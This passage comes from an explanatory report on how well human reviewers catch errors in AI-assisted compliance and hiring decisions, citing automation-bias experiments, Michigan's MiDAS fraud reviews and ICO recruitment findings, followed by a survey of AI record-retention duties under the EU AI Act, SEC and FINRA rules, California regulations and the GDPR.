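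Real analysts probably do worse than this one, because people get worse at spotting things they rarely see. An analyst who clears forty of these alerts a day will meet real misconduct about once every three days. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An analyst who missed 30% of the 90 guilty messages would confirm 63 instead of 86. Reviewing chats is different from searching pictures, but a bank that tests its analysts on a set of cases that is half guilty shouldn't expect the same results in their daily work.

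The analyst also never sees the ten guilty messages that the software didn't flag. The bank can find those only by sampling unflagged messages.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a second analyst of the same quality rereads the 586 confirmed messages, and the two analysts make their mistakes independently, the odds that a confirmed message is guilty improve by another factor of 19. About 81 guilty messages and 25 innocent ones remain. This takes fairly little work, since the second analyst reads only a seventeenth of the alerts.

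But the two analysts may well make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms a false alert with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the probability that both confirm it is p² + ρp(1 − p). The following table applies this formula to the 9,999 false alerts with p = 5%, and assumes the analysts' mistakes on correct alerts have the same correlation.

| Correlation between the analysts' mistakes | Innocent messages both confirm | Guilty messages both confirm |
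|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 262 | 83 |
| 1 (identical) | 500 | 86 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 leaves almost five times as many innocent messages as independent review. Such a correlation arises easily. If the AI summary states that the trader advised a friend to sell shares, and both analysts read the summary instead of the chat, both will be wrong for the same reason. A second analyst who can see the first one's verdict has a further reason to agree. The second analyst is most useful to the bank when they read the original messages without seeing the score, the summary or the verdict.

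How the bank combines the two opinions also matters. Requiring both analysts to agree makes sense before a dismissal, where a false accusation does great harm. For a suspicion report, the bank might keep a case open if either analyst finds it suspicious. If the analysts judge independently, the bank would then keep cases open on nearly all of the 90 guilty messages, but also on about 975 innocent ones. The second analyst would also have to read every alert that the first had cleared.

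Some firms will want to use another AI system as the second reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The systems missed partly different errors, which is a reason to combine them. However, the seven errors that they all missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. An AI summary that leaves out the discussion of crude oil contains the same kind of error. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a bank that pools the output of several systems will probably get the false alarms of each.

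### Experiments with human reviewers

Psychologists began to study automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. Researchers call the first mistake an error of omission, as when an analyst overlooks a message that the software didn't flag. They call the second an error of commission, as when an analyst confirms a false alert.

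These results come from outdated technology, but experts make the same mistakes with newer systems. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions.

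In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with recommendations from ChatGPT. The group that received ordinary recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group that received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to assess its output critically, so a training certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors. Current models make fewer mistakes than the one in the experiment, but this doesn't necessarily make reviewing easier, because it is harder to stay alert for rare mistakes.

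A survey of 319 office workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, also from 2025, suggests one reason. People who trusted generative AI more reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The workers described their own behaviour, so the survey can't show how many errors they missed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Some experiments have found none. The most relevant experiment for staff decisions is a large one by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

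In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done a sum-solving task or repaid money in a game, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well one of their choices had performed. One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

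The warning made no measurable difference to how often the professionals followed the AI, because both AIs influenced them equally. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, even though the overseers knew about it.

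Yet Gaudeul and colleagues don't blame automation bias. The professionals often ignored the advice. When the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. They overrode the AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. A compliance department with these reviewers would record a high override rate and still make discriminatory decisions. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the study as a reason not to rely on human checks alone.

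Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a related problem, selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more persuaded by a prediction from an algorithm than by one from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. However, its participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

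The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case that alertness may fade.

Reviewers' existing opinions may explain why these findings differ. A radiologist who is unsure what a shadow means has reason to rely on the system, whereas most people already have an opinion about whom they would hire. A disciplinary panel could make both kinds of mistake, accepting a weak alert about a junior trader whom nobody trusts and rejecting a strong one about a popular head of desk.

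### Should reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer?

Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on this and other "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer is less reliable, because explanations can also increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, which is rarely true of a summary of a week's chats.

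In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested forcing functions with 199 people who had to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates. The forcing functions made some people decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, others click to see it, and others wait for it. These three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also disliked the designs that worked best, so a bank's analysts will probably complain about similar designs.

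Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's seems to make people more independent but also more stubborn. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who did this agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Having the analyst decide first is probably worthwhile for dismissals, because wrongly confirming an accusation is worse than asking for more evidence. It's less attractive for suspicion reports, where a stubborn analyst may clear a real case. It also takes longer, because the analyst has to read the messages without help. A bank with 10,089 alerts could require it for every case that may lead to discipline and for a random sample of the others.

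### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Experiments last an hour or two and nobody loses any money, but the US state of Michigan provides a comparison from real decisions. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. After protests, the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

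| How the agency made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A 2024 explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School still cites the figure and also describes the $20 million settlement that the victims received after waiting nearly nine years.

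Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, but human involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random. The referred cases may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. Even when the agency reversed a finding and cleared someone, it said that in most cases the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

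The 44% matters at least as much as the 85%, because in nearly 10,000 cases an investigator was involved and the agency still made a fraud finding that it later withdrew. An interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of this. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter.

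This fails, for example, when a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports wages of $6,500, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the worker appears to have been employed while claiming to be out of work. An investigator who accepts the average will see fraud, and a second investigator who accepts it will make the same mistake. This is the correlated mistake from the table above, and on these figures it accounted for about a third of staff-involved cases reviewed by then.

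Reviewers would have needed different information to catch the error. A weekly breakdown from the employer would have settled most of these cases, but the agency found employers reluctant to provide one and reversed cases when none arrived. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A disciplinary investigator who hears from the trader before deciding has a similar advantage over one who only rereads the file.

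Michigan stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its staff now make every finding and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

### Recruiters who read only the best applications

Some cases in Michigan never reached a person, and the ICO found that many in British recruitment reach a person who hardly looks at them. Its report *Recruitment rewired* says more than 30 employers using automated recruitment tools voluntarily talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The tools scored applications, tests and interviews. Most employers regarded them as decision support because a hiring manager saw the scores and chose who went through.

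The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers prioritised the highest scores, and that the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager is trained to review everyone but looks at the candidates marked green, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. This makes the decision human for green candidates but automated for red ones, even though they applied for the same job and the same manager handled them all.

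The managers have an understandable reason. The ICO found that employers often use such tools to hire faster for jobs that attract many applicants. One example in its *Key findings* is a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Reading each application for three minutes would take 500 hours.

This way of working also hides the tool's mistakes. If a weak candidate gets a high score, the interview will probably reveal it, but a strong candidate with a low score never gets an interview. Employers told the ICO that early filtering for the "right" candidates had improved staff retention. They may be correct, but they can observe only the people they hired. To learn whether the tool rejects good candidates, they would have to interview a random sample of those marked red. Similarly, a bank that reviews only its highest-scoring alerts can't tell how much misconduct it misses among the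 rest.

The ICO did not audit these employers or examine outcomes, so its report contains no error rates. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than other employers. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Findings like these led the policy researcher Ben Green to argue that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green found that the research mostly contradicts this.

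Green thinks an ineffective safeguard makes matters worse. An agency that wants to buy a questionable system can answer critics by promising that an official will check every decision. The promise creates a false sense of security, so the agency adopts a system it would otherwise have had to reject. When the system then harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the official for not catching the error, though they chose the system and the official had only a few minutes to look at its output.

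Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Staff overrode many of the errors, even when this required a supervisor's approval, although nobody had told them about the fault.

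This shows that people can catch errors in real decisions with serious consequences. But unlike many reviewers, the hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. If a caller described a serious injury and the screen showed a low risk, the contradiction was obvious. The Michigan investigators who relied on averaged wages had nothing that contradicted the computer. An analyst who reads only the summary is in the same position as those investigators, and would need to read the trader's chat to be able to catch errors as the hotline staff did.

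Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, but he is still right to demand evidence. The Allegheny result justifies human review in Allegheny, but a bank would still have to show that its own analysts catch errors. The approval before launch that Green proposes can stop a bad system, but it can't catch an otherwise good system's misreading of one message about crude oil, so somebody still has to look at individual cases. A city council can vote on a child welfare algorithm, but no public body would vote on a private bank's surveillance software. The nearest equivalent is a regulator that asks the bank for its test results.

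### How to test and improve reviewers

Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure how many reviewers catch. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and identifies them to the screener afterwards. A bank can add a few old or invented cases to the analysts' queue, some with an innocent message and an incriminating summary, others with an incriminating message and a reassuring summary. Using only one kind would reward analysts who confirm every case or clear every case. The bank must also be able to remove every planted case before it reaches a regulator or a personnel file.

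There is some evidence that planted cases improve performance as well as measure it. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to make volunteers more careful with rare targets failed. But short retraining periods, in which targets were common and volunteers learned at once whether they were right, improved their performance even after targets became rare again. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some of 24 participants to failures of an automated aid while they learned to run a simulated plant. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

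Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can exaggerate how many mistakes a reviewer catches. In its experiment, an AI model reviewing draft client briefs caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, because these left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other planted errors. A bank should take its test cases from mistakes its system has really made, and include summaries that leave something out.

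Judging individual analysts on a few planted errors requires care. If an analyst catches seven of ten, their true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. For a team that catches 70 of 100, the range is about 60% to 79%, which is narrow enough to compare two ways of working.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. In the same experiment, the AI reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. It then looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. The reviewer was a model, so the numbers don't carry over to people, but an analyst who has heard only the vendor's "99% accurate" has also been told that errors are rare.

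The evidence that a heavier workload makes people miss more errors is old but fairly clear. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers who monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks missed many of its failures, whereas those who only monitored it caught nearly all of them. This supports limiting the number of cases per analyst but doesn't show what the limit should be. A bank could find out by randomly giving some analysts twenty alerts a day and others forty, with the same planted errors in both queues.

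Override rates are easy to monitor but hard to interpret. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the AI constantly without preventing discrimination, while a low rate may only mean that the system is accurate. Setting a target rate would be worse than having no figure at all, since analysts could meet it by rejecting alerts at random. The rate is most useful as a warning. If it falls from 8% to 1% in the month after a software update, either the software has improved or the analysts have stopped reading the alerts, and testing them with planted errors can show which.

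Holding reviewers accountable has better experimental support. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid than other students did. A bank that measures its analysts mainly by the number of alerts they close makes them accountable for volume rather than accuracy.

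Finally, reviewers can lose the skills their judgement depends on. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop.

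*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes, as a remedy, that banks measure reviewers' competence before automating a task, give them regular exercises on realistic cases, and require a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification. The paper's simulations test other parts of its design, and the Polish study shows that skills can decline, but not that practice preserves them. A bank could test this too by having analysts judge a few dozen alerts without the software every month and comparing the results with a baseline, which it must collect before switching the software on.

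## Which records must be kept, and for how long?

A bank can compare its analysts with a baseline only if it still has the old results. A trader who appeals against a dismissal needs to know what the analyst saw at the time, which may have been a summary that nobody saved. Legal retention periods for this material range from six months to the lifetime of the firm, and most of the rules are older than the AI systems they now apply to.

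### The system, the event and the human act

Records of the system describe the software, including its design, test results, versions, alert thresholds and standing instructions. One set of these records covers thousands of cases. In the trader's case, the records would show which version of the surveillance model was running that Friday and what score triggered an alert.

The event record for each use of the software consists of the input messages, the prompt, the resulting score and summary, and the time. Software can store all of this automatically.

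Records of human review cover who reviewed the output, what they saw, what they changed and why. Software can capture some of this, such as when the analyst opened the chat, but the analyst has to supply the reasons.

A firm needs all three records. Without the record of the system, it can't tell whether the fault behind one wrong alert also affected other employees. Without the record of the event, nobody can know what the analyst read, because a language model may write a different summary the next time. Without the record of the human act, the firm can't show that anybody really reviewed the case. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show this.

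Firms often mistake a description of who is responsible for review for a record that the review took place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, their decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is better than a chart, but a firm can write most of it before its first case. It would show who could have stopped the trader's dismissal, but the firm would still need the case notes to show whether that person read the chat.

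### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and for employment uses they start in December 2027. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

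The article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That log must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't expressly require the log for a misconduct score to name the human reviewers.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which such logs don't capture. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and machine, whether the system kept to its declared role, where a person checked it, how they corrected errors, what evidence supported the output and who was responsible for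 the final decision.

This is sound practical advice, but the legal argument is doubtful. Since the legislators listed the reviewers for biometric systems, a provider can argue that they deliberately left reviewers out elsewhere. A software company also can't log a corridor conversation between an analyst and a manager. The GDPR is a stronger basis for the same duty, because Article 5(2) requires a firm to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A bank that claims a person decided on the dismissal must be able to prove it.

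In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the paper's examples, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot of the advice, but an employee who never saw the AI summary in their own case has to rely on the employer's log.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a disciplinary case. If an alert in January leads to a dismissal in May and a lawsuit in September, the log could be gone before the court asks for it. An employer could hardly call six months appropriate for a system that supports dismissals, but under the Act the employer makes that judgement first.

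Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control." If a vendor runs the system on its own servers, the vendor may hold most of the logs, so the bank needs a contract that lets it obtain them. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. Five years after a dismissal, the surviving records may therefore show how the model worked in general, but not what it produced about the trader.

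According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires. A bank therefore doesn't need a second archive, and its trade surveillance logs would normally follow the five-year periods common in that field. The retention period is less clear for a misconduct score that only human resources uses, since no financial rule obviously sets one. A cautious bank would treat six months as the minimum and choose a longer period based on how late an employee can sue.

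### The American rules for brokerages

US brokerages have had detailed record rules since the 1930s. The SEC's Rule 17a-3, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR), lists the records a firm has to make. They include a daily list of trades, a memorandum of each order and, for each employee in the securities business, an application form with ten years of work history and any discipline by an authority or exchange. The list has no heading for scores, prompts or model versions, so a firm has to work out where they belong.

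Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep trade lists and ledgers for six years, and business communications and order memoranda for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. For any record that FINRA's own rules require without naming a period, FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* sets a default of at least six years. That default doesn't apply to every record. For example, a separate FINRA provision applies the SEC's three-year period to staff correspondence and internal messages.

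The provision closest to AI surveillance concerns reports that a firm produces to look for unusual activity in customer accounts. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires the firm to keep these reports for eighteen months or be able to produce them again promptly. If the firm has since changed its software and the new system can still produce the report from the old data, the firm must explain each change that affected the report. If the new system can't produce it, the firm must provide the parameters it used at the time.

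Saving the search parameters instead of the output works well for a fixed rule. A firm that searched in March for customers who traded more than 10,000 shares before an announcement can repeat the search in December and get the same list. A language model may rank the same customers differently in December, even if nobody has deliberately changed anything, so an examiner can't use its parameters to determine what the analyst saw. A firm that uses a language model should save the original output.

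A different paragraph covers the system itself. It requires firms to keep every version of their compliance and supervision manuals until three years after they stop using them. If a manual states that software closes alerts below a threshold score, it should also include each change to that threshold. But the paragraph doesn't mention test results, so a firm could comply and still have no evidence that the threshold was sensible.

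A firm must keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or with a complete audit trail that shows when each change was made and, where applicable, which individual made it. The trail must contain enough information to recreate the original record. An AI agent that rewrites an analyst's case note therefore needs its own login, because otherwise the trail will attribute the agent's wording to the analyst.

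### Is a prompt a record?

Suppose an analyst at a New York brokerage asks a language model to check a broker's March chats for signs of insider dealing. The firm clearly has to keep business chats. Whether it must also keep the prompt and the answer depends on whether they fall under Rule 17a-4, which covers communications sent and received, including inter-office memoranda, that relate to the firm's "business as such".

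*AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan (*Business Law Today*, June 2026), sets out both sides of the question. In its hypothetical case, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft the firm's procedure for reviewing employees' personal trades. The firm adopts the text, which turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, but the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the responses.

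The argument against retaining prompts is that they are like search queries or spreadsheet commands. Communication normally takes place between people, and nobody expects a brokerage to archive its calculations as correspondence. Compliance work may also fall outside the firm's "business as such", if that means trading securities. Because the rule expressly adds inter-office memoranda, it may not cover other texts that have no recipient.

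*How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (Kumayama, Michael and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a meeting summary left in an application has been neither sent nor received, but becomes a communication once somebody emails it. By this logic, the firm would have to keep the analyst's summary if it was sent to a supervisor, but not the prompt that produced it. The supervisor could then read that the broker "appears to have shared inside information" without learning that the analyst had asked the model to find exactly that.

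The opposing argument is that a prompt is like a message to a colleague, because the exchange looks like a conversation and goes to an AI company whose staff may read some of it. FINRA already treats what a firm's chatbot tells investors as the firm's communication. Diamond and Sheridan add that prompts can show how much care went into a compliance decision, which is the kind of evidence the rules exist to preserve. Staff could hide shortcuts if firms were allowed to discard prompts.

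Some of these arguments are too broad. Google also receives search queries and employs people who could look at them, but hardly anyone would call a search a message to Google's staff. That argument also fails for a model that a brokerage runs on its own servers. FINRA's position on chatbots concerns text that reaches an investor, so it doesn't cover cases where the only reader is the employee who asked. But the claim that compliance isn't part of the business has become harder to defend. The brokerage Arete, which had not kept text messages about compliance and outside sales, argued that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and did not cover some of the texts. A federal court in Illinois rejected those arguments in February 2026.

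Agents make both comparisons less useful. Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* describes 134 "digital employees" at the bank BNY, each with its own login credentials and a human manager. If one emails an analyst that an alert looks harmless, the email is very hard to distinguish from an inter-office memorandum. If it passes the same conclusion to another agent through a database, no person receives it, though it may matter just as much.

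The generative AI section of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists practices that firms "may want to consider". These include ongoing monitoring of prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", and tracking which model version a firm used and when. These suggestions create no duty to keep every prompt. But FINRA also states that its existing rules on supervision and recordkeeping apply to generative AI as to any other technology, so a firm must still keep anything that another rule requires it to keep.

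Later statements have not changed this. *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (PYMNTS, August 2026) reported that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set AI-specific retention requirements. On 15 October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (quoted in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*). The SEC published its examination priorities on 23 October. Following an executive order, it now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", so searching its recent documents for "AI" may miss them. According to National Law Review, the legal standards have not changed with the terminology.

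The SEC may soon narrow the rule itself. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that "business as such" has been in it since 1961 without a definition, and that the SEC's agenda of July 2026 lists the planned changes as deregulatory. The industry has pressed for this after years of fines over staff who discussed business on private phones. Its trade group, SIFMA, counts nearly 100 settlements and more than $2.2 billion in penalties, and has asked the SEC to exempt AI-generated meeting transcripts, according to The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?*

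ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) gave October as the target for proposals on both brokerages and investment advisers. The brokerage proposal had apparently not appeared by early December. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC told the White House in November it could soon propose lighter rules for advisers.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed to reduce advance approval by letting brokerages decide, based on risk, which advertisements and other retail communications a manager must approve before use. In return, brokerages would have to keep evidence that they had carried out their supervisory procedures, as Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* explains. A firm that lets AI check its advertisements would therefore need records of human supervision, even for advertisements that no one had individually approved.

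Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large fines over missing prompts. That may be right, but the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so a later administration could still pursue a firm for a prompt it deleted in 2026. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that firms wary of compliance risk limit staff to approved platforms that save prompts and answers. Saurack reports that firms are moving in this direction and recommends that they also preserve versions and audit trails for any AI used in supervision.

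For these three kinds of decision, a firm should keep the exchange whatever the SEC decides about the phrase. If an analyst clears or accuses a broker because of an AI summary, the summary is part of the reason for the decision, and the prompt may explain why the summary reads as it does. The firm can discard prompts that have no bearing on such a decision, such as a request to make a routine email more polite.

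### California's four years and IOSCO's expectations

California has one of the clearest rules on keeping records of AI use in employment. Since October 2025, its Civil Rights Council's regulations have required employers to keep automated-decision system data for four years from the date of the record or of the personnel action, whichever is later. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, and data used to customise it for an employer.

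These rules, unlike the state privacy agency's, also cover systems that only help a person decide, so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the duty to keep records. Suppose a brokerage in Los Angeles gives a broker a high misconduct score in January 2027 and dismisses the broker in June 2028, partly because of that score. It must keep the score until June 2032. It should also have the scores of colleagues who kept their jobs, because a court would need to compare older and younger brokers' scores to tell whether the software treated older brokers more harshly.

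XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the toolkit calls for inventories of a firm's AI, logs of AI-generated outcomes and explanations of the system's logic. Without an inventory, a firm may not know which departments use AI, so if a supervisor asks for all outputs about one trader, the firm can't know whether it has found them all. After publishing the toolkit, IOSCO surveyed industry practice on governance, disclosure and recordkeeping.

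### When a lawsuit is likely

Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it may have to keep records past their ordinary retention period. In the US, the duty to preserve relevant evidence begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which may be months before anyone files a complaint. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) explains that American courts treat prompts, outputs and usage logs like other electronic evidence. The firm must preserve a prompt that is relevant and under its control, even if the prompt is not a "communication" under Rule 17a-4.

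Many chatbots delete conversations automatically, so a firm can destroy evidence by doing nothing. It needs a legal hold, an instruction that suspends deletion of anything relevant to a dispute. If the firm loses evidence because it took no reasonable steps to keep it, and nothing can replace that evidence, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. If the firm meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the missing material was unfavourable to the firm.

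A legal hold can cover a very large number of records. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve vast quantities of output logs, and later cleared the way for it to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations. The conversations were anonymised to protect privacy, but they were not exempt from disclosure.

A firm also cannot count on legal privilege to keep prompts secret. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI tool were not privileged. Other courts have been more lenient in civil cases, comparing the tool to ordinary software. If an investigator types a theory about the trader's guilt into a public chatbot, the trader's lawyer may be able to read it.

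Keeping everything also gives an opponent more careless prompts and rejected drafts to search. Spencer Fane recommends that firms set a fixed retention schedule and apply it consistently. Deleting a prompt the week after a complaint arrives looks like concealment, but a firm can defend deletions that follow its normal schedule.

### Data protection sets a limit

Most record rules set a minimum retention period, but Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets a firm keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the firm's purposes require. The article sets no fixed period, so the firm has to justify the one it chooses.

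Where EU or national law requires a bank to keep a record for five years, this does not really conflict with limits on keeping personal data, because the legal duty justifies keeping it. Some laws set both a minimum and a maximum retention period. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations require firms to keep customer and transaction records for five years after the relationship or transaction ends, and then to delete the personal data unless an exception applies, such as a court case.

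Records are harder to justify keeping when no law requires them. The chance that ten years of alerts might help train a better model is a weak reason for a bank to hold accusations against named employees. A US parent company may ask its Frankfurt branch to follow an American retention schedule. American law doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so the branch would have to rely on its legitimate interests and weigh them against those of its staff.

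Technology can also make records hard to delete. In 2019 Berlin's data-protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data in an archive that had no way to delete what the company no longer needed. The company challenged the fine in court. A bank that stores its logs in a form nobody can erase, as the SEC's rule allows, should set an expiry date for each record at the start.

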